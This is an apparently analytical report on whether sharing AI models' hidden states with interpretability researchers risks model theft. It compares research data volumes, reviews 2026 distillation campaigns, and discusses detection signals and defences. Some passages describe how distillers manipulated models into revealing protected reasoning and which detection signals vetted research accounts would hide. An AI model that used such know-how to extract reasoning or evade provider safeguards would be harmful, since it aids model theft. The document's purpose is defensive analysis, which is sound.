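Prices are moving the other way. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 20 per cent less for their latest top models than for the previous ones, while disks have become more expensive. Cheaper inference lowers p, which raises the threshold. If a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape cost $1.98 per million output tokens, DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4-Pro, a single layer would need a g of 1.5.

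Finally, a provider might withhold the model's written reasoning from customers. The text they still received would then be much less useful for teaching a skill like mathematics, and hidden states computed during the reasoning might make up for some of the loss. However, a programme that gave researchers those states might well give them the reasoning too, which is far less data.

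## How much activation data interpretability research collects

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's hidden states represent and how they affect its behaviour. Some of their methods use a few hundred hidden states, while the largest published project stored about 110 petabytes. A provider can therefore only judge whether a request for activations is unusually large by comparing it with what the method normally needs.

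### Probes, patching and steering

To train a probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and runs them through the model. The probe reads the hidden states, usually at one layer, without changing them, and learns to predict the label. Many probes need only one vector per example, such as the hidden state at the last token. With 10,000 examples (an assumed number) and a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape, the vectors from one layer would take up 143 MB. For a probe that reads every token, they would take up 143 GB at 1,000 tokens per example.

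Activation patching changes hidden states to find out which ones matter. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They recorded the model's hidden states on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then ran each prompt again with noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. During these noisy runs, they put the original hidden states back one at a time. A state that brings the right answer back probably carries the fact. They averaged their results over about 1,000 statements. Even at 20 tokens per statement, that is only 20,000 tokens, although the model has to process them again for every state tested.

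Steering changes hidden states to control what the model writes. The researcher adds a direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state h during generation:

h′ = h + αd

Researchers can find a direction that represents a property by comparing a model's hidden states on examples with and without that property. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues used only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

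*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes its directions from sparse autoencoders instead. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. Experiments like this need little data once someone has trained the autoencoder, but the training takes far more.

### Lenses and models that read activations

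A lens converts a hidden state from the middle of a model into a prediction of the next token. The simplest lens applies the model's own final step to the hidden state, but this can give a poor idea of what the model will eventually predict. A trained lens therefore adjusts the hidden state first:

prediction = softmax( W · norm( A·h + b ) )

W is the model's output matrix and "norm" is its final normalisation. Training adjusts only A and b. The usual loss is the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. This is the same loss as in output distillation, with the whole model as the teacher and the lens as the student. But the lens is not a copy of the model, because it works only on hidden states that the model has already computed.

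In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They read six places in each of its 80 layers, plus one at each end of the model. Training took 250 steps of 393,216 tokens, or about 98 million tokens. Saving every vector at 16 bits would have taken 7.9 MB per token and 776 TB overall. The researchers avoided this by training the lenses while the model ran, which took about 360 machine-hours with four GPUs per machine. They also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B to confirm that the method works at that size.

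The same study gives a good reason to read so many places. The researchers used lenses to look for signs of toxic text in an 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to reduce toxicity by changing the activations. Changing the places with the strongest signs often worked poorly (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43). The outputs of the feed-forward parts had the weakest signs of toxicity, yet changing them reduced it the most, which a researcher who read only the most promising layer could have missed.

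An outside researcher who received only hidden states could not train these lenses, because the formula uses the model's output matrix. The provider would have to share the matrix or run the training itself.

Other methods use a language model to interpret hidden states. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what instructions it was following. The natural language autoencoders discussed earlier are similar but produce a description instead of answering a set question. Patchscopes, which Pettyjohn and colleagues describe as complementary to lenses, needs no training. The researcher inserts a hidden state into a prompt that asks for an explanation, and the model's answer is the interpretation.

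The amount of data depends on how many hidden states go with each question. Training such a model on a million questions with 50 hidden states each (both assumed numbers) would require 50 million hidden states. For one layer of a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, they would take up 717 GB.

### Sparse autoencoders for a single layer

Sparse autoencoders, introduced earlier, describe each hidden state x with a few dictionary entries, or features. The network first computes how active each feature is and then adds up the corresponding directions:

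f = σ( Wₑ·x + bₑ )

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Here σ sets most entries of f to zero, and each column of W_d is the direction for one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Some versions add a penalty for each active feature, and others keep only the k most active ones.

Rare features are one reason this can take so much data. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear about five times in 5 million tokens and 8,000 times in 8 billion. Training an autoencoder only requires reading hidden states, but testing one often requires changing them too, because researchers put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model, or remove one feature and measure the damage.

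Academic studies usually fall at the lower end of the range. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used about 210,000 hidden states from one layer of a very small model, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained on 1.5 million tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used 5 million tokens for most of its tests on ten models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 500 million tokens at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

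Companies have trained much larger autoencoders on their own closed models. In 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* described one with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) described a later one with 2.1 million features, for the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The researchers worked for OpenAI, so the activations did not have to leave the company.

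The interpretability company Goodfire has done similar work on other developers' very large open models. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Their download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, lists a custom reasoning dataset for one and a public mathematics dataset for the other. Steering R1 worked only after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". This kind of experiment therefore needs access to the hidden states while the model is reasoning.

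Goodfire then collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the company recorded one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. Without compression, activations of width 7,168 would take up 43 TB at 16 bits per value, so compression saved roughly a quarter.

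Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording, and ten machines finished in six hours. They were this fast partly because the model didn't generate text during recording. Goodfire had prepared any model-written answers in advance and passed them in as input. Together, the machines produced about 2 GB of hidden states per second before compression, more than a 10 Gbit/s link can carry.

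### How many tokens an autoencoder needs

Many projects may not need billions of tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million hidden states with a reference version trained on 500 million. When the reconstructions were put back into the language model, its predictions were only slightly worse with the 5-million version than with the reference. Results for the 25-million and 50-million versions were generally very close to those for the reference. More data did not consistently improve results on several other tests, such as whether a single feature can identify a concept.

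The individual features changed much more. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched those in the reference after training on 5 million hidden states, and 29 per cent did after training on 50 million. A small sample is therefore enough for good reconstructions, but a researcher who wants to claim that a particular feature exists has a reason to ask for more.

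More data would not make the features fully reproducible, because they also depend on the autoencoder's random initial weights. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

Better training methods could further reduce the amount of data needed. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replaced the usual one-step encoder with a procedure that refines its estimate of the active features several times. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, their method matched Google's published autoencoders at identifying concepts from single features after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion Google used.

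These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for smaller models, but a model the size of Kimi K2 needs billions because the larger model represents more concepts and finer distinctions. This is plausible, but Goodfire does not report a test with less data. A provider could reasonably ask a researcher to start with 50 million tokens and show that the results improve with more.

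### Collections that cover a whole model

The largest projects train autoencoders for every layer so that other researchers don't have to train their own. For Google's Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders, covering all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B version. They read activations at three places in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state after the layer. They used 4 billion tokens for autoencoders with about 16,000 features, 16 billion for those with about a million, and 8 billion for the rest.

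The project saved about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) of activations to disk at 32 bits per number. Sending that much data over a 10 Gbit/s link would take about 208 days. The token counts are close to the 3 to 20 billion estimated earlier for copying a model's abilities, so a request for billions of tokens is not by itself evidence of theft.

Its successor covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 PB, nearly five times as much as the first. Transferring that much data over the same link would take 2.8 years. According to the technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also called *Gemma Scope 2*, the team studied the chat versions using real users' prompts from public datasets and answers written by the Gemma models. They adapted the autoencoders they had already trained on ordinary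 text.

The Qwen team's collection covers seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models, with 272 layers in total. It uses only the hidden state after each layer. Running a billion tokens through all seven models would produce 1.8 PB of hidden states at 16 bits per value.

According to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google and the Qwen team both trained on their own private data. The paper uses public text to train its own autoencoders for three Qwen models, which didn't require the Qwen team's help because anyone can download the weights. None of these collections required a provider to send hidden states to an outsider.

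### Methods that need several layers at once

Researchers train an ordinary autoencoder on activations from one layer, so they can use different documents for different layers. Training on one layer at a time becomes a problem when a feature is spread across several layers, because each autoencoder learns only part of it, or several learn the same feature.

Cross-layer transcoders address this by modelling how the layers work together. For each layer, they compute a set of features from the input to the feed-forward part. These features then help to predict the feed-forward output of that layer and of every later one. If fₖ is the set of features from layer k, the prediction for layer m is:

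yₘ ≈ D₁ₘ·f₁ + D₂ₘ·f₂ + … + Dₘₘ·fₘ

Each D is a learned matrix that links one layer's features to another layer's output. The full formula also has a constant term. To calculate the error at layer 20, the trainer needs the inputs to layers 1 to 20 and the output of layer 20, all for the same token.

A student trained to match the teacher at several layers also needs activations from those layers for the same text, because its loss compares the two models' hidden states for the same token. A request for many layers of the same text can therefore serve either interpretability research or distillation.

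McDougall and colleagues note that the input data for these methods grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of parameters grows with the square of that number. A model with 61 layers would need 1,891 D matrices. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

The team also trained crosscoders for every size of model. Crosscoders reconstruct the hidden states of several layers from one shared set of features. These read just four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the model's depth. The commercial draft models described earlier also use four layers.

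The table compares the methods by the space each would need if the researcher saved everything. It applies each method's token count to the DeepSeek-V3 shape at 16 bits per number. The token counts for the probe, the question-answering model and the cross-layer transcoder are assumptions, as is the length of the statements used for patching.

| Work | Tokens | What it reads | Size if saved | Changes hidden states? |
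|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with one vector per example | 10,000 | 1 layer | 143 MB | No |
| Steering direction from 256 prompts | 256 | 61 layers | 224 MB | Yes, when steering |
| Patching with 1,000 statements | 20,000 | 61 layers | 17 GB | Yes |
| Small autoencoder study | 5 million | 1 layer | 72 GB | Only in tests |
| Model that answers questions about activations | 50 million | 1 layer | 717 GB | No |
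| Medium autoencoder study | 500 million | 1 layer | 7.2 TB | Only in tests |
| Goodfire's Kimi K2 study | 3 billion | 1 layer | 43 TB | Yes, when steering |
| Typical Gemma Scope autoencoder | 8 billion | 1 layer | 115 TB | Only in tests |
| Lenses throughout the model | 98 million | 368 places | 519 TB | Only in later experiments |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder | 40 billion | 1 layer | 573 TB | Only in tests |
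| Cross-layer transcoder | 1 billion | 2 places in each of 61 layers | 1.75 PB | Only in tests |

The number of places in a model where activations are recorded can affect storage as much as the number of tokens. The lens study used about 1/400 as many tokens as OpenAI's autoencoder, yet the two would need similar amounts of storage. Both would need more than the 410 TB in the earlier middle estimate for theft.

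### Storing activations or generating them on the fly

Researchers don't have to save all the activations they use. Llama Scope trained its 256 autoencoders on activations that were generated during training and then discarded. In the process Ghosh and colleagues describe, the trainer feeds text through the language model and collects the hidden states from the chosen layer in a temporary buffer. The autoencoder trains on small batches from the buffer, and hidden states from new text then replace the old ones.

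The buffer can stay small however long training lasts. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their data in groups of about a million activations. For one layer of a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, a buffer of that size takes 14 GB, whereas saving the activations for 8 billion tokens takes 115 TB.

If activations are generated during training and not stored, a second training run has to generate them again. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs so that they could try different settings and retrain autoencoders. They expected generation on the fly to be better if disks were too small or too slow, or if researchers knew all the settings in advance, since one pass through the text could then train every version at once.

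At the list prices used earlier, storing activations is much cheaper than regenerating them when only one layer is needed, but not when every layer is. Researchers who train cross-layer transcoders therefore have more reason to generate activations during training.

Google could keep 110 PB of activations because it owned both the models and the disks. An outside researcher could also avoid exporting activations by training on the provider's machines, and either storing the activations there or generating them during training. If the training code runs on the researcher's own computers, generating activations during training saves only disk space, because every hidden state still has to cross the network.

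The hidden states used to train the autoencoder take up roughly 30,000 times as much space as its finished weights. The hidden states for 8 billion tokens total 115 TB, while the weights of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features and a width of 7,168 take up 3.8 GB at 16 bits.

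## How distillation through text interfaces has been detected

Nobody has reported a theft through hidden states, so the best practical evidence about detection comes from AI companies that caught others distilling their models from text outputs. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described such campaigns, and three American security agencies issued a joint advisory about them. The suspects used ordinary accounts rather than research access.

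### The campaigns

In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
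|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use and coordination of tools |

Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, the 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, near the top of the earlier estimate of 3 to 20 billion for copying ten broad skills. DeepSeek's share would be only 150 million tokens. The mathematics run behind the earlier estimate used 320,000 sequences, about twice the number of DeepSeek's exchanges, so those exchanges might have helped copy one skill but would have contributed little to copying a frontier model's full range.

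As plain text, 16 billion tokens take up 64 GB, which a 10 Gbit/s link can carry in under a minute, so the transfer was too small to draw attention.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that the three companies above, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

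Later that month, OpenAI reported a different kind of campaign, which targeted protected reasoning. This is the text a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI shows to customers only in summary. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity OpenAI observed to the first week of July. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

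The campaign grew slowly, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. These figures count attempts and users, so they don't measure how much reasoning the operators obtained.

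Google has published less. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

### The signals that providers name

Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies mention many warning signs between them, which fall into three groups:

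- **Content.** Distillers send many variations of the same prompt and concentrate on a few skills that are valuable for training. Some ask the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, or to grade answers so that the grades can guide a student's training.
- **Volume and timing.** Accounts send requests in step with one another. New accounts reach their maximum usage at once, cheap subscriptions carry far more traffic than one person would generate, or the throughput resembles that of a large business.
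- **Identity.** Supposedly separate customers share payment methods, network addresses or infrastructure. Request metadata (information that accompanies a request besides its text) may point to a particular person or employer, and other AI companies may recognise the same actors.

Most of these signs mean little by themselves. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any customer might do. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times, all directed at the same narrow ability.

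Volume per account is an especially unreliable sign of distillation. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, or more than 3,400 per account. In the two busiest days of the July campaign against OpenAI, each user sent about four prompts. A usage limit strict enough to stop the July campaign would have blocked almost every legitimate customer.

### What gave each campaign away

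Finding a campaign and identifying who is behind it are separate tasks, and the providers used different signals for them.

| Campaign | What linked the requests | What identified the developer | When the provider caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Metadata that led to specific researchers | No date published |
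| Moonshot, against Claude | No details published | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | No date published |
| MiniMax, against Claude | No details published | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans | During the campaign, before MiniMax released its model |
| July campaign, against OpenAI | A shared pattern of extraction requests | No evidence published | Fully disrupted about four weeks after the earliest activity |

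Anthropic attributed the three campaigns against Claude mainly through identity signals. It says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that industry partners who had seen the same actors confirmed some of them. It does not say which signal first alerted it to each campaign. In describing distillation attacks generally, it puts the most emphasis on repetition and narrow focus across many accounts, and it notes that Moonshot's mixture of account types made the coordination harder to detect.

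OpenAI's public evidence about the July campaign concerns the content of the prompts, which resembled one another. Few users sent enough of them to stand out. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons.

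Anthropic presents the MiniMax case as a success because it could observe the campaign from data collection to the launch of the finished model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model partway through, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. Detecting a campaign early did not guarantee ending it early, because the resellers replaced banned accounts. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that replacements appeared within hours. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

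The four weeks OpenAI needed in July would be too long against a well-organised distiller. At the rate assumed earlier for an account with 500 simultaneous requests, a model could write about 60 billion tokens in that time, three times the highest estimate for copying ten broad skills. The agencies' advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign to 2024, which implies much longer delays, but companies may have known about the activity long before the agencies published. OpenAI had already sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek in February 2026.

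### Denials and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The second point is true, and Anthropic and the American agencies accept it, but it doesn't address their complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. The accused companies have said much less in public. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article quotes no reply.

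Outsiders cannot check most of the attributions, because the underlying account records are private. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Either the period or the list must be wrong. This doesn't undermine the general finding, but it's a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

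There is more dispute about how much the campaigns helped than about whether they happened. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' progress depends on it "in significant part". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, July 2026) urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

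The published counts of exchanges aren't enough to determine how much the campaigns contributed to the finished models, because that also depends on how good the answers were, how many the developer kept, and how well its model would have performed without them. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the question, since they compete with the companies they accuse and both support tighter export controls on chips. Even if the campaigns contributed little, they are useful evidence for a provider that wants to detect distillation.

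### Defences introduced in autumn 2026

In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explained why it considered the defences of the time insufficient. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported large improvements. Both concentrated on protecting the model's written reasoning, but their main figures measure different things.

| Company and date | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October | 90 to 99 per cent less | Reasoning tokens that distillers extract through Anthropic's own platform |
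| Anthropic, October | Below 0.1 per cent | Legitimate requests that the system blocks by mistake |
| OpenAI, November | From 54.0 to 0.2 per cent | Success of simulated attackers in extracting reasoning from earlier prompts |
| OpenAI, November | From 22.9 to 0.9 per cent | Success of simulated attackers in extracting reasoning from the current prompt |

Anthropic's first figure comes from real traffic. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as early evidence about how much data distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure excludes any campaign it missed.

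Anthropic's new protection uses classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and compared the strength of the new protection to that of its safeguards against biological weapons.

The importance of a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate depends on how rare distillation is. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch every one, they would block about as many legitimate requests as illicit ones. Customers may also have to pay for a blocked request even though the model returns no answer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

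OpenAI's figures come from an internal test. The company published them in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, and the fullest description is in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Six AI models played the attackers, with only the information available to an outside user, and adapted their approach to the target's behavior. OpenAI averaged their success rates against GPT-6 Astra with its September launch safeguards, and against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

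Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how much real distillation has fallen, because human attackers may try things that the six models did not. OpenAI published no false-positive rate.

Several measures contributed to the improvement. OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for its reasoning, and separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, including the instructions the model sends to outside tools. The interface also ties protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. A second set of defences looks for links between accounts. When OpenAI finds a coordinated group, it bans all the accounts together, and these bans remove thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

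OpenAI also tested how much the protection matters. It trained two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security tasks, one using the teacher's full reasoning and the other using the summaries that customers see. After a little reinforcement learning, and with the largest allowance for reasoning, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2. On a second security test, the scores were 38.4 and 30.6. With a much smaller allowance, the copy trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0 against 13.6.

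Training on full reasoning therefore seems to help a student most when the student has room to reason at length. The student trained on summaries still reached respectable scores, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. The four figures in the table don't cover distillation from ordinary answers.

The protection also harms honest users. When developers' software shortens or edits a conversation, they lose the reasoning that followed the edit, which can make the model slower, more expensive and less accurate. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

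The American agencies also recommend that a provider subtly alter its answers when it suspects distillation. This might be tolerable for a customer who wants a summary of a document, but it could ruin an experiment, because a researcher who unknowingly received altered hidden states would draw conclusions from data the model didn't produce.

### A few vetted research accounts

A research programme might have 20 approved accounts, while a public interface has millions. Many of the signals that exposed the text campaigns would be missing or would look like ordinary research. Someone using a single account would show no synchronised activity across accounts, and members of one research group would be expected to share a payment method, a network and a set of prompts. A sudden burst of maximum usage would also be normal, since Goodfire's study of Kimi K2, described earlier, ran 3 billion tokens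 in six hours.

In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic used metadata to trace fraudulent accounts to named researchers. In a vetted programme, the same metadata would usually lead back to the name on the application, which reveals nothing about the person's intentions. The metadata would still help if someone else were using the account, for example after stealing a password. Otherwise, the provider has to do most of its identity checks before approval, by finding out who employs and funds the applicant and whether they are building a competing model.

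That check can fail. Anthropic lists educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and has tightened verification for both. Those programmes presumably admitted far more people than a programme giving access to hidden states would, so a provider could examine each applicant for hidden-state access more closely.

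The provider would still see the content of the prompts. Prompts that cover coding, mathematics and tool use in great depth are more useful for training a student than prompts chosen to study a topic such as how a model represents deception. However, a narrow focus on a valuable skill is weaker evidence against a researcher than against an anonymous customer, because some research projects study that skill. Goodfire, for example, needed reasoning data to study a reasoning model. Repeated prompts are also weaker evidence against a researcher, since controlled experiments often use many versions of one prompt.

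The provider would also still see total volume and could compare it with a written proposal, which it never has for an ordinary customer. A request for 5 billion tokens is normal for training a large autoencoder but hard to explain for training a probe. With so few accounts, staff could ask researchers about anything odd instead of relying on a classifier, and a false alarm would lead only to a conversation. A ban would also be more effective, because a researcher who lost approval could not return under another name within hours.

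Reports from other companies might still help if the same group had asked several developers for similar data. The provider would also have a record, which no text campaign produces, of how many hidden states left its machines and from which layers.

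## What activation requests can reveal about their purpose

A provider that serves hidden states can count exactly how many it sends, because every request specifies the text and the layers. Stealing a model this way would also involve a large amount of data compared with ordinary traffic. Assuming all of a provider's customers together receive a trillion tokens of text a day, that text would take up about 4 TB. A single account downloading hidden states continuously at 10 Gbit/s would receive 108 TB in the same day.

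A provider can therefore notice such traffic with little more than a measure of its volume. Judging its purpose is much harder, because some interpretability projects need just as much data. A correct judgement only helps if the provider reaches it before it has sent most of the data.

### Theft and research compared

A simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a distillation account on a text service with an honest heavy user. The two had similar numbers of sessions per day (about four and five) and similarly predictable prompts. But 95 per cent of the distiller's use went through the programming interface, compared with 25 per cent of the honest user's. That difference would disappear in a research programme, where everyone would use the programming interface.

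The table gives a similar comparison for hidden states. It uses the earlier token counts, including the assumed figures for probes and cross-layer transcoders.

| Feature | Theft | Probes | Patching and steering | Lenses | One-layer autoencoders | Many-layer dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 1.5–20 billion | Up to 10 million | Up to 20,000 | About 100 million | 5 million to 40 billion | 1–16 billion |
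| Layers per token | One to all | Usually one | One to all | All, at several places in each | One | Four to all |
| Text | Valuable skills, often in the teacher's own words | Labelled examples on one subject | Short prompts about one behaviour | General text | General text, chats or reasoning | General text or chats |
| Repeated or paired prompts | Many variations on a task | Sometimes pairs | Usually repeats or pairs | No | No | No |
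| Changes to activations | No | No | Yes | Only in later experiments | Only in tests | Only in tests |
| Logits as well | Usually | No | For a few answer tokens | For every token | Only in tests | Only in tests |
| What the user needs to take away | Hidden states, or a student trained on them | The probe | Measurements | The lenses | The autoencoder | The dictionaries |

Volume separates theft from probing and patching. The smallest theft estimated earlier would export 11 TB from a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape. On the same model, a probe that reads every token needs 143 GB and a patching study needs 17 GB, so the theft would export at least 75 times as much data as either.

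Patching also produces a recognisable pattern, in which the researcher sends the same short prompts repeatedly while changing the activations. A thief has no reason to do this, so interventions are good evidence that someone is doing research, although they don't prove that every hidden state the account exports is for that research.

Lens training looks more like theft, because it needs the model's final probabilities and its hidden states for the same tokens. A lens researcher may even want logits for only the most likely tokens, as distillers commonly do. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested a version of their method that keeps only the top 256 next tokens. On GPT-2 Small, this reduced peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and made the final layer's lens only slightly less accurate (its KL divergence from the model rose from 0.043 to 0.054).

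A provider could still distinguish theft from a lens study by counting tokens, since the smallest theft would need about 15 times as many as the largest lens study. But saving everything that study reads would take more than 410 TB, the middle estimate for theft, so a provider that recorded only bytes would find the study more suspicious than the theft. The provider therefore needs to record tokens and layers separately.

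### Where dictionary training overlaps with theft

A provider could not tell theft from the larger autoencoder projects by the size of the request, the number of layers or the speed. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three layers, roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the model, using 8 billion tokens for each. An outsider who wanted activations from as many tokens and layers of a closed model with DeepSeek-V3's shape would need 344 TB of data. The middle estimate for theft is similar, at 7.1 billion tokens from four layers.

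The text in a request reveals more about its purpose. Lieberum and colleagues used pretraining-style text, which would be of little use to a thief whose student model is already capable. But researchers who study reasoning or chat models may need the same kind of text as a thief, and then the text doesn't distinguish between them. A request for activations on a billion tokens of model-written mathematics is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove theft.

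A request for logits can also hint at its purpose. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden states, so training it doesn't require logits. Researchers need them only for testing, which takes far fewer tokens. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their autoencoders on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. A researcher who asked for logits on all 8 billion training tokens would need to explain why. The absence of such a request is weaker evidence of innocence, because the OPRD experiments described earlier trained students on hidden states alone.

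The order of the data can also help reveal a request's purpose. A student model has to match each hidden state to the right token, whereas an autoencoder for a single layer can train on shuffled states. Researchers still need the text to interpret a feature, because they read the passages that activate it most strongly, but a smaller sample might be enough for that. This difference doesn't help a provider distinguish distillation from methods that span several layers, which also need matched states.

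A provider can use these differences to distinguish theft from most research. They are least reliable for the few projects that need billions of tokens, which are also the only ones large enough to hide a theft. But a provider could examine those few by hand.

A provider cannot detect a later change of purpose by examining traffic. For example, a group might export hidden states for an autoencoder and later decide to train a student model on them.

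### What existing theft detectors measure

Researchers began building automatic detectors of model theft before large language models were common. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential early method for image classifiers. When a client submits an image, the method measures how far it is from the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares the new image with only a selection of the earlier ones.

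Distances between an honest client's images should roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The attacks of the time created new images by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size, which produced many almost equal distances. Once the method has more than 100 distances, it discards outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = ( Σᵢ aᵢ · x₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σᵢ ( xᵢ − x̄ )²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. W is close to one if the distances follow a bell curve. The method raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

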